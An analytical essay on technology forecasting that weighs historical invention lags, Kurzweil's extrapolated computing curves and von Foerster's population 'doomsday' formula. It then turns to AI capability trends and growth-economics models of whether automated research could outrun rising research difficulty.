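In 1962 the economist John Enos found that 35 inventions outside oil refining took an average of about 14 years to go from invention to commercial introduction, ranging from 1 year for a refrigerant to 79 for the fluorescent lamp. In a 1966 study of 20 major innovations for a US government commission, Frank Lynn put the average time from discovery to the start of commercial development at 30 years for 1885–1919, 16 years for 1920–44 and 9 years for 1945–64. Part of that fall may be an illusion, because a 1966 study couldn't include post-war discoveries that would take 30 years to reach commercial development.

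In 1973, the Battelle research institute studied ten innovations, including the heart pacemaker, the contraceptive pill and the videotape recorder. The time from conception to first realisation averaged 19 years and ranged from 6 to 32. All three studies covered only inventions that had succeeded, so they can suggest how long a successful invention takes, but not how likely an idea is to succeed or how long someone should wait before giving up on it.

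Researchers have also checked forecasts against events. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel assess the list in 2002, and it judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and on time, but about 80 per cent of those for computers and communications. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar difference in 2018 when they scored 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020. Overall accuracy was high, but forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical weapons.

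Turchi (2022), drawing on 60 years in the field, recalls in *Fusion power's future* that the reactor was expected in 10 years when the research programmes were 10 years old, and in 20 years when they were 20 years old. Takeda (2023) examined forecasts in 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. Scientists were optimistic until the 1980s, then grew more pessimistic, and in 2001 put commercial fusion 53 years away. They have become more hopeful since the 2010s. In Gizmodo's *Why is fusion energy always 10 years away*, Takeda says the average predicted wait has fallen from 28.3 years two decades ago to 17.8 years now, and calls this progress. It is progress, but the wait fell by only 10.5 years over those two decades, so the expected date is now nearly a decade later.

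Forecasts of human-level AI have shown a similar pattern. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 of them in 2012 and found that over a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, with little difference between experts and amateurs. Many of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so the study provided more evidence about how people forecast than about how often they were right.

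Albright attributed the success of the computing forecasts to decades of steady improvement in the underlying hardware. Kahn and Wiener could extend that trend, but they had no comparable one for most of the other technologies on their list.

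## Dating the singularity by extending growth curves

The computing forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list did well because a steady trend continued, and Kurzweil bases his dates for the singularity on the same trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. His points curved upwards on a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line. By his reckoning, performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

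Moore's law describes only the fifth of these technologies, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide. He describes the progress of each technology as an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off as engineers exhaust the method. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he adds that engineers have more reason to look for a replacement as the limits of the old method become clear. When they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they turned to transistors. This is the strongest part of his case, because the overall trend had already continued through four such changes.

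Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023 and, around 2049, as much as all human brains combined. His better-known forecasts, described in an essay on his ideas, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), are that AI will match people at every task by 2029 and that merging with machines will multiply human intelligence a billionfold by 2045. He keeps both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

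Kurzweil concedes that his curve stays finite even when it looks vertical to people today, so his date for the singularity depends on the threshold he chooses. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he chose the time when the machine intelligence created each year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence when he wrote. If he had chosen a million times instead, and performance doubled every year, his date would have been ten years earlier.

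### Three laws of growth

If a quantity *x* grows in proportion to its size, then d*x*/d*t* = *rx*, and its growth is exponential:

*x* = *x*₀e^(*rt*).

It doubles every (ln 2)/*r* years. If growth slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling *K*, then d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*), which gives the logistic curve, the simplest S-curve:

*x* = *K*/(1 + (*K*/*x*₀ − 1)e^(−*rt*)).

If growth is proportional to the square of the quantity, then d*x*/d*t* = *ax*², and its growth is hyperbolic:

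*x* = 1/(*a*(*t*₀ − *t*)).

A quantity that grows hyperbolically becomes infinite at the date *t*₀. A quantity that starts at 1 and at first grows by 10 per cent a year reaches about 2.5 after nine years and 2.7 after ten if its growth is exponential. If its growth is hyperbolic, it reaches 10 after nine years and becomes infinite after ten. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains that the name "singularity" comes from mathematical cases like the hyperbolic one.

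Kurzweil derives his curve from a simple model in which computing power per dollar is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Both therefore grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises and the curve becomes a double exponential, which is steeper but still finite on every date.

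Kurzweil's basic model assumes that twice as much computing power produces knowledge twice as fast. More generally, knowledge *W* might grow as d*W*/d*t* = *cW*^*p*, with *p* = 1 in Kurzweil's model. If *p* were ½, knowledge would eventually grow only as the square of time, and if it were 2, knowledge would become infinite on a definite date. Past prices alone aren't enough to determine *p*, because research effort was rising too.

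Exponential and hyperbolic growth are easy to confuse. Kurzweil has written that people could repeat the twentieth century's progress in 20 years at the pace of 2000, but that because the pace is rising, they would do it in 14 years and then again in seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess keeps halving the interval and finds that the fifteenth step takes about eight hours. He calls this absurd and attributes it to exponential growth, but intervals that keep halving imply hyperbolic growth. Under exponential growth, with the pace doubling every decade as Kurzweil estimated, the fifteenth step takes about eleven months.

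It is also hard to tell an exponential from the beginning of an S-curve, as LessWrong's *Technological forecasting* points out. Suppose two logistic curves start at 1 with the same value of *r*, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000,000. When the higher curve reaches 50, the lower one is at 47.7, about 5 per cent less. With ordinary measurement errors, a forecaster couldn't tell which ceiling applied. When the higher curve reaches 1,000, the lower one is at 500 and the difference is obvious.

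### How far computers are from their physical limits

Critics often object that exponential growth must run out of resources, as it does when rabbits fill a new habitat. Kurzweil answers that matter and energy could support vastly more computation than today's machines perform. He expects computers to stay well short of the physical limits this century but to come close to them within a couple of centuries.

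The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated such a limit in 2000. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. By *E* = *mc*², a kilogram of matter has 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so its limit is

2 × 9 × 10¹⁶/(π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

To reach that rate, Lloyd's computer would have to use all of its one-kilogram mass as energy for the computation, and it would resemble a plasma at about a billion degrees. In 2023 a graphics card that cost about $1,000 and weighed a kilogram or two performed about 5 × 10¹³ calculations a second, so there is room to improve by a factor of about 10³⁷ before reaching the rate of Lloyd's computer.

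Lloyd's figure is an upper bound on how good a computer can be, whereas Drexler tried to show that people could build machines at least as good as his designs. Even a computer a trillion times slower than Lloyd's limit may be impossible to build, so Lloyd's calculation provides very little evidence about step 3, feasibility in principle.

Even if engineers could reach the limit, they couldn't infer from its distance how fast they would get there. A factor of 10³⁷ is about 123 doublings, which would take 123 years at one a year and more than 300 at one every two and a half years. Progress could also stop far short of the limit. Airliners cruise at about a quarter of a kilometre a second, roughly a millionth of the speed of light, yet they have not become faster since the 1970s. Kurzweil can cite the distant limit against the claim that physics will soon stop the growth of computing, but he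 needs other evidence that growth will continue.

People may also stop wanting more computing power before the limit is reached. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) expects growth in computing to stop at least 25 powers of ten short of 10⁵⁰ for this reason, just as people stopped asking for thinner pocket calculators. But machines could still become hundreds of billions of times faster before then, so this would not prevent Kurzweil's dates from being met.

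### A population formula that becomes infinite in November 2026

The clearest test of a singularity forecast comes from population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural dangers and improving its living conditions. Growth per person would then increase with the number of people *N*:

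d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*).

With the values that best fitted the estimates, the solution is

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *t* is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The population becomes infinite in November 2026, and the paper gave the date as Friday the 13th.

The curve fitted the estimates to within about 7 per cent, and the calculated uncertainty in the date was five and a half years. But that margin holds only if the same law of growth continues. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster didn't believe the population would become infinite. He used the equation to draw attention to population growth, and proposed reducing the average family to slightly more than two children.

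| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

For decades the formula seemed to work. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The mathematician Brad Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. But the growth rate had dropped below the formula's in the mid-1970s, so anyone who checked the growth rate could have seen the problem about twenty years earlier. The formula gives about 1.7 trillion people for early October 2026, while the actual population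 is a little over 8 billion.

The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* says the formula failed because it doesn't allow for finite resources. That would explain why the population can't become infinite, but population growth slowed while food supplies were still increasing. Modis thinks it slowed mainly because rising living standards gave people things they would rather do than have children. He also cites a calculation by the physicist Cesare Marchetti that the Earth could support 10¹² people, more than a hundred times the present number. If Marchetti was even roughly right, the population was far below any physical limit when its growth slowed.

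In von Foerster's model, more people lead to better technology, and better technology supports more people. The second half of this loop failed because people who could afford more children chose to have fewer. In *1960*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2019) treats this as the cancellation of an earlier singularity. He suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers without population growth. That is a reason to take hyperbolic growth seriously again, but the population formula can't predict the new date because it has no term for machines.

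### Modis on S-curves and milestones

Modis argues that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the beginning of an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that a new S-curve starts when an old one levels off. Modis answers that the whole series may follow a larger S-curve. In such a series, the individual steps last longest in the middle and become shorter towards the end. Modis estimates that if an industry replaces its products three times as often as it used to, the technology behind them is about 87 per cent exhausted. Kurzweil takes shorter intervals between new technologies as a sign that progress is accelerating. The intervals alone aren't enough to determine who is right, because we can't tell from them where the larger curve levels off.

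Modis tries to estimate a trend's ceiling from the point at which the trend begins to affect society seriously. In his examples of American oil production, Moore's law and world population, this happened at 7 to 13 per cent of the ceiling, so he concludes that a trend at this point can grow at most fourteenfold. But he can calculate the percentage only if he already knows or assumes the ceiling. The ceiling can also depend heavily on the choice of data. Population figures for the twentieth century gave him a ceiling of about 9 billion people, while figures for the last two thousand years gave 1.75 trillion.

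Two of Modis's sceptical forecasts have failed. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's Poulson, the newest chip he considered, had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, about 30 times as many. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 per cent of the population to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years, though he allowed for another period of growth later. By 2022 it had passed 60 per cent.

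Modis has a better case against the evidence that history itself is accelerating. Kurzweil used a chart of major events, from the Big Bang to the internet, for which Modis had collected the data. To measure change, Modis assumed that all the events were equally important and defined importance as the change an event introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is then

Δ*C*ᵢ = *I*/Δ*t*ᵢ,

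where *I* is the importance of each event and Δ*t*ᵢ is the time between event *i* and the next. The result is a measure of how closely the chosen events are spaced, so adding a recent event automatically makes change seem faster.

Modis admits that the data are weak. He supplied the dates for one of his fifteen timelines himself and guessed another, and some of the data came from a biology professor's class assignment. He also suggests that the acceleration may be an illusion, because people remember more events from the recent past than from the distant past. If historians in any century remember one great event from 10 years earlier, one from 100 years earlier and one from 1,000 years earlier, the gaps between events will always shrink towards their own time, even if the pace of change never varies.

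Modis fitted an exponential to these data, and it put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change by about 2023. An S-curve put the next milestone in 2033. In a later paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis found that none of three milestones predicted by the exponential had appeared. This is good evidence against extending that exponential, but only if one accepts his judgement of what counts as a milestone.

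His S-curve has also predicted poorly. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) counts AI, together with big data and social media, as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted and 14 years later than the exponential did. In 2012 Modis thought change had peaked in the mid-1990s, but his new curve peaks at about the present, with the next milestone around 2050. The new curve fits its data closely, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect), but it has three adjustable numbers and only 13 data points.

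### Nordmann's objection and the Foresight Institute's reply

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, doubts that technology as a whole is accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power. He was born in 1956 and thinks he has seen less change, apart from computers and reproductive medicine. He also points out that Moore's law held partly because chip companies adopted it as a plan and spent enormous sums to keep up. People in other fields can't assume their technologies will improve at the same rate.

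One of Nordmann's examples is communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts expected the technology to match speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that sending the bits took intense concentration, and that making it easier would require much better knowledge of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

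He was right about the date but may have underestimated how far engineers would get. A twentyfold gain every four years would have matched ordinary speech by about 2013. In 2023 two American teams reported that implants had let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, a little under half the speed of conversation. Computers decoded their brain signals as they tried to speak, so they no longer had to send each bit deliberately.

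Nordmann makes a similar point about medical devices that take many measurements from one drop of blood. Doctors already have more data than they can use, so faster measurement won't produce better diagnoses until they understand disease better. This is a serious problem for any forecast based on one fast-improving part of a technology, because the slowest necessary part can delay the whole technology.

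Some readers defended the singularity in comments on Nordmann's article. One wrote that computers were still nowhere near the limits set by physics, but this doesn't answer Nordmann's objection that the rate of progress in one field is no guide to the rate in another. Another reader replied more convincingly that a singularity depends on whether people can build an AI that improves itself, not on whether technology in general accelerates. On that view, a singularity is still possible, but the general trend can't be used to date it.

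*What Singularity?*, a reply from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, concedes that middle-class daily life has changed little since the 1950s. The writer blames opposition to visible technologies such as nuclear power, and says basic science kept advancing while people blocked its uses. If that opposition weakened, or another country ignored it, engineers could use half a century of "pent-up knowledge" and progress could seem to happen almost overnight.

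This could be true of nuclear power, where opposition reduced construction. But the Foresight Institute calls nanotechnology the most obvious example, and opposition doesn't explain why experimenters still build with only a few atoms at a time. The reply also lists mapping the human brain as a scientific achievement, although nobody has yet mapped its connections. Even if the explanation is right, the date of the breakthrough would depend on a change in public opinion, which we can't predict from a chart of computer prices.

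### Slower chips and missed dates

Chip makers ran into trouble well before 2019. Until about 2005, smaller transistors could run at lower voltages, so engineers could make chips faster without making them hotter. Then current leaking through the transistors made it impractical to keep lowering the voltage, and clock speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles a second. Engineers put more processors on each chip instead, which helps only with work that can be divided among them. Chips also became much more expensive to develop, and a leading factory now costs more than $20 billion.

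The critics in Big Think's *What's the Big Idea?* say that Kurzweil's date depends on Moore's law. He can fairly reply that he measures calculations per dollar, whichever technology performs them, but growth has slowed by that measure too. Kurzweil had reported a doubling every year and expected the pace to increase. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of graphics chips had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006.

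His forecast for 2023 therefore failed by his own estimate of the brain's power. The $1,000 graphics card fell short of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by a factor of about 400, or about 50 with the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use. Kurzweil had said that even a large error in his estimate of the brain would move the dates by only a few years, but the delay depends on the doubling time. A 400-fold shortfall takes less than nine years to make up at one doubling a year, but more than 21 at one every two and a half years. His forecast that supercomputers would match a brain by 2010 was closer. They reached his figure in about 2013, partly because governments paid for bigger machines.

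Assessments of Kurzweil's other predictions also differ widely. In 2010 he judged 86 per cent of his 147 predictions for 2009 correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong later judged only about half of the 2009 predictions they assessed correct. In 2020 another group judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 plainly false. Scores vary partly because his wording leaves room for argument. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives the example of his claim that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant only that they would become smaller and more common, the prediction was right but unremarkable.

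### How reliable cost trends are

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested extrapolation more systematically. They collected past costs for 53 technologies, made forecasts from each earlier date using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant average decline plus a random amount. Because the random amounts add up, a bad year can leave the cost permanently above the old trend.

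In the simplest version, a forecaster who estimates the trend from *m* years of data and looks τ years ahead has a typical error, in the logarithm of the cost, of

σ√(τ + τ²/*m*),

where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the average rate exactly. With 20 years of data and yearly shocks of 10 per cent, a forecast will typically be off by a factor of 1.3 after five years, 1.9 after 20 and nearly 4 after 50. If the cost falls by 10 per cent a year, being off by a factor of 1.9 means being about six years early or late.

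Farmer and Lafond found that a version of their model with correlated shocks described the actual forecast errors well. This is better support for extrapolation than a few successful predictions, and it comes with a measured margin of error. They also found that costs fall at very different rates across technologies, which supports Nordmann. But they studied technologies whose costs were already falling, such as solar panels, so their model can't forecast when a machine that nobody has yet sold will arrive.

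### AI trends up to late 2026

AI researchers now have trends based on more direct measures of what machines can do than computer prices. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same work. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and later updates put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent.

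METR's table from January 2026 gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time for cyber capability at 4.2 months, using tasks that the systems complete 80 per cent of the time. The tests have since become too short for the best systems. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks don't give reliable measurements beyond that. These tests therefore can't show whether the trend has continued since the spring.

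Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The highest score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put that model at 167 in September. Since 2024, the highest score has risen by roughly 15 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before. Recent progress is therefore linear on the index but exponential on METR's horizon, which doubled about six times between GPT-4 and GPT-5 while the index rose by 24 points. Because the two measures track much the same progress on different scales, the shape of either curve alone can't show whether intelligence itself is growing exponentially.

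The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) found in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Rapid gains on research-level mathematics are hard to reconcile with the view that AI had nearly stopped improving. They also make Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI look more plausible than it did in 2001, although he expected detailed brain scans to be the most promising route.

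Forecasters still disagree widely about when AI will match people. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. The definition required AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the July 2026 estimates were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a stronger kind. Much of the difference comes from how each group defines general intelligence.

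If METR's trend continues from 16 hours in March 2026, seven doublings would bring the horizon to about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. That would happen around the end of 2027 at 89 days per doubling, or around the end of 2029 at 196 days. But the forecast would describe only a system that succeeds half the time on year-long versions of METR's tasks. To date a singularity from it, a forecaster would also need to know how much such a system could speed up the design of its successors.

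## Whether automated research can outrun rising research difficulty

Machines that do research won't necessarily speed it up for long, because each discovery may leave harder problems to solve. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised this objection to Kurzweil, which they called the complexity brake, in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, the brain, which they thought was getting harder to understand as scientists looked more closely and found more variation among its neurons.

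AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI is unlikely by 2045. They argued that it needs software as well as fast computers. Engineers could get that software by understanding the brain, copying one, or writing something equivalent from scratch, but copying a brain also requires knowing how its parts behave. Allen and Greaves saw no sign that brain science or AI research was accelerating, and they expected both to slow as further progress became harder.

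In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored his later book, which he said he had written to answer critics who thought that software was "stuck in the mud" or the brain too complicated. He argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and only about half of that concerns the brain. He also cited a planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster chips accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

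The genome limits how long the instructions for growing a brain can be, but even short instructions can be very hard to work out from the finished brain. The planning problem is better evidence because it shows that software can improve faster than hardware. However, it is only one problem, and the figures don't show how much research the improvement took.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that engineers can model systems they don't understand. The leading AI systems of 2026 support that objection, since their makers trained large networks on data without copying or explaining a brain. AI Impacts objected instead that Allen and Greaves never measured how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go. Without those measurements, nobody could tell whether the brake was strong enough to keep AI from reaching human level by 2045.

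### How much research each advance takes

Economists have measured something like the complexity brake in other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treated a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, then divided the growth rate by that number to get research productivity.

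Computer chips are their best-known case. As the American Economic Association explains, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years means growth of 35 per cent a year. Keeping up that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in crop yields, new drugs, medical treatment and individual firms. In the US economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had slowed. They calculated that the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews these results alongside other studies, and the blog Nintil cites a follow-up that extended the method beyond the United States.

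Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether "harder" is the right word to describe research. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add far more transistors than the first had. The writer finds it odd to expect constant effort to produce constant percentage growth.

This objection doesn't change the data, but it shows how much the trend in output per researcher depends on the unit of measurement. Doubling every two years would have raised density about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. With 18 times as many researchers by 2014, each would have contributed an eighteenth as much percentage growth as a researcher in 1971, but about 165,000 times as many additional transistors per chip.

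### When the feedback accelerates

Whether AI research can accelerate depends on how quickly problems get harder compared with how quickly AI adds to research effort. Let *A* be the level of a technology and *S* the research effort. In a standard model from growth economics, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI,

d*A*/d*t* = *cS*^λ*A*^(1−β),

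where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to extra effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is ½, doubling the effort raises the rate only about 1.4 times, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast problems get harder. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

*g* = *cS*^λ*A*^(−β).

If β is zero, constant effort produces constant percentage growth. If β is positive, constant effort produces slower and slower percentage growth.

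Now suppose that AI does the research, so that *S* grows in proportion to *A*. In suitable units *S* = *A*, and the growth rate becomes

*g* = *cA*^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, *A* grows at a rising percentage rate and, in this model, becomes infinite on a definite date. If λ is smaller than β, *A* keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate. If they are equal, *A* grows exponentially.

For example, suppose λ = 1 and *A* starts at 1 and initially grows at 50 per cent a year. If β is 0.5, *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/4)², which becomes infinite after four years. If β is 1.5, *A* = (1 + *t*/4)².

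| Difficulty (with λ = 1) | Time to reach 4 times the starting level | 16 times | 64 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 2 years | 3 years | 3.5 years |
| β = 1 | 2.8 years | 5.5 years | 8.3 years |
| β = 1.5 | 4 years | 12 years | 28 years |

Falling research productivity therefore isn't enough to prevent an explosion. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 6.7 per cent a year, while chip density grew by 35 per cent a year. To keep the growth rate of density constant, β × 35 must equal λ × 6.7, so if λ is 1, β is only about 0.19. If research effort had risen in proportion to density, progress would have accelerated sharply, but effort rose more slowly because chips couldn't do the research. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3, which would be far too high for an explosion if λ is 1.

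*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes the same possibility without the formula. Progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more work than the last, if more contributors work in parallel and share their results. The paper calls a process recursive self-improvement only if each system helps produce a successor that is more efficient at making further improvements, and these gains continue.

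The formula also helps assess Naam's argument that an AI might design only a weaker successor. Suppose each system can build on all earlier research. If the total research needed to reach intelligence *A* is proportional to *A*², intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If the total is proportional to *A*³, another possibility that Gwern Branwen's essay quotes from Naam, intelligence grows with the square root of time. Successors keep getting better in both cases because they don't have to repeat the work that produced their predecessors, but neither case is an explosion.

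### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours, but he doesn't claim that such an intelligence explosion is physically impossible.

He begins by arguing that growth both so fast and so sustained would be extraordinary, so he wants many excellent reasons to expect it. That is reasonable to ask of anyone confident of an explosion, but it gives no estimate of β.

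Thorstad then argues that good ideas get harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. AI systems doing research might have better memories and learn faster, but they would face the same dwindling supply of easy discoveries. He adds that even a slow decline in research productivity would become severe over many cycles of self-improvement.

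These are good reasons to think β is positive, but as Thorstad acknowledges, many arguments for a singularity already assume falling research productivity. In the model, a small positive β does not stop the acceleration, however many cycles there are, as long as λ stays larger. His argument would be stronger with evidence that β itself rises as the easy ideas run out, or that it already exceeds λ.

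His argument about bottlenecks is a reason to doubt that research effort would grow in proportion to *A*. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Researchers could then do a decade's work in a year, but no more than that unless someone removed the bottleneck. He also points to the physical limits that have slowed chip makers, but these matter less if AI improves its software on existing chips.

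Thorstad's last general argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but he doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

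As with Epoch's Capabilities Index, though, whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential gains, and METR proposed one in 2025, its time horizon. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or doubled every five or six months. The time horizon has grown almost as fast since 2019, though better algorithms also contributed. Nobody has shown that a system with twice the horizon is twice as good at designing AI.

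### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers cites Turing as evidence that more intelligent machines would be proportionately better at designing machines. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas. It can't show that returns will stay high through many generations of machines. He also objects to Chalmers's inference from intelligence to skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was, but none of them did what he did. Both objections succeed, leaving Chalmers's premise with little support.

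Bostrom's defence in *Superintelligence* is more detailed. He says the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power, the skilled effort going into improving a system, divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement. He gives five reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Three concern improving an emulated brain, giving an AI more to read, and running it on better hardware. Thorstad finds all three plausible but sees no reason to expect the gains to be large or lasting enough for an explosion. The other two are that one clever insight might complete the software and that general reasoning might suddenly become good enough to drive further improvement. Thorstad considers these mere restatements of the hope for an explosion.

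Bostrom gets an explosion from his equation by supposing that capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says would be roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Recalcitrance would then fall as capacity rose. Thorstad replies that effort on chips was far from constant, since it grew 18-fold. He is right, and this is a serious error in Bostrom's use of the history. In the growth model, Bostrom effectively assumes that β is zero, but the figure for chips is about 0.19.

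Thorstad goes too far, though, when he concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware had increased. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for a *unit* of improvement. Each researcher was adding far more transistors by 2014 than in 1971, so by that definition recalcitrance had fallen about 165,000-fold. His rejection of Bostrom's model therefore depends on the separate claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware capacity.

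### Estimates for AI software

Chip density is a poor guide to AI software, so several groups have tried to measure the software directly. For this they don't need λ and β separately. When effort and technology have both grown at steady rates,

*r* = λ/β = (growth rate of the technology)/(growth rate of effort).

If AI then makes effort grow in proportion to the technology, progress accelerates when *r* is greater than 1.

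In 2024 Ege Erdil and his colleagues at Epoch AI estimated *r* for several kinds of software, including about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition, with wide margins of error. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, accepted that ideas get harder to find but argued that *r* for AI software could well exceed 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a model with a central estimate of 1.2 for *r* and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that full automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would produce more than ten.

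An *r* of 0.8 would at first be hard to tell from one of 1.2. If λ is 1, each doubling of the software's efficiency slows growth by 16 per cent when *r* is 0.8 and speeds it up by 12 per cent when *r* is 1.2. After ten doublings, growth would be less than a fifth as fast as at the start in the first case and more than three times as fast in the second.

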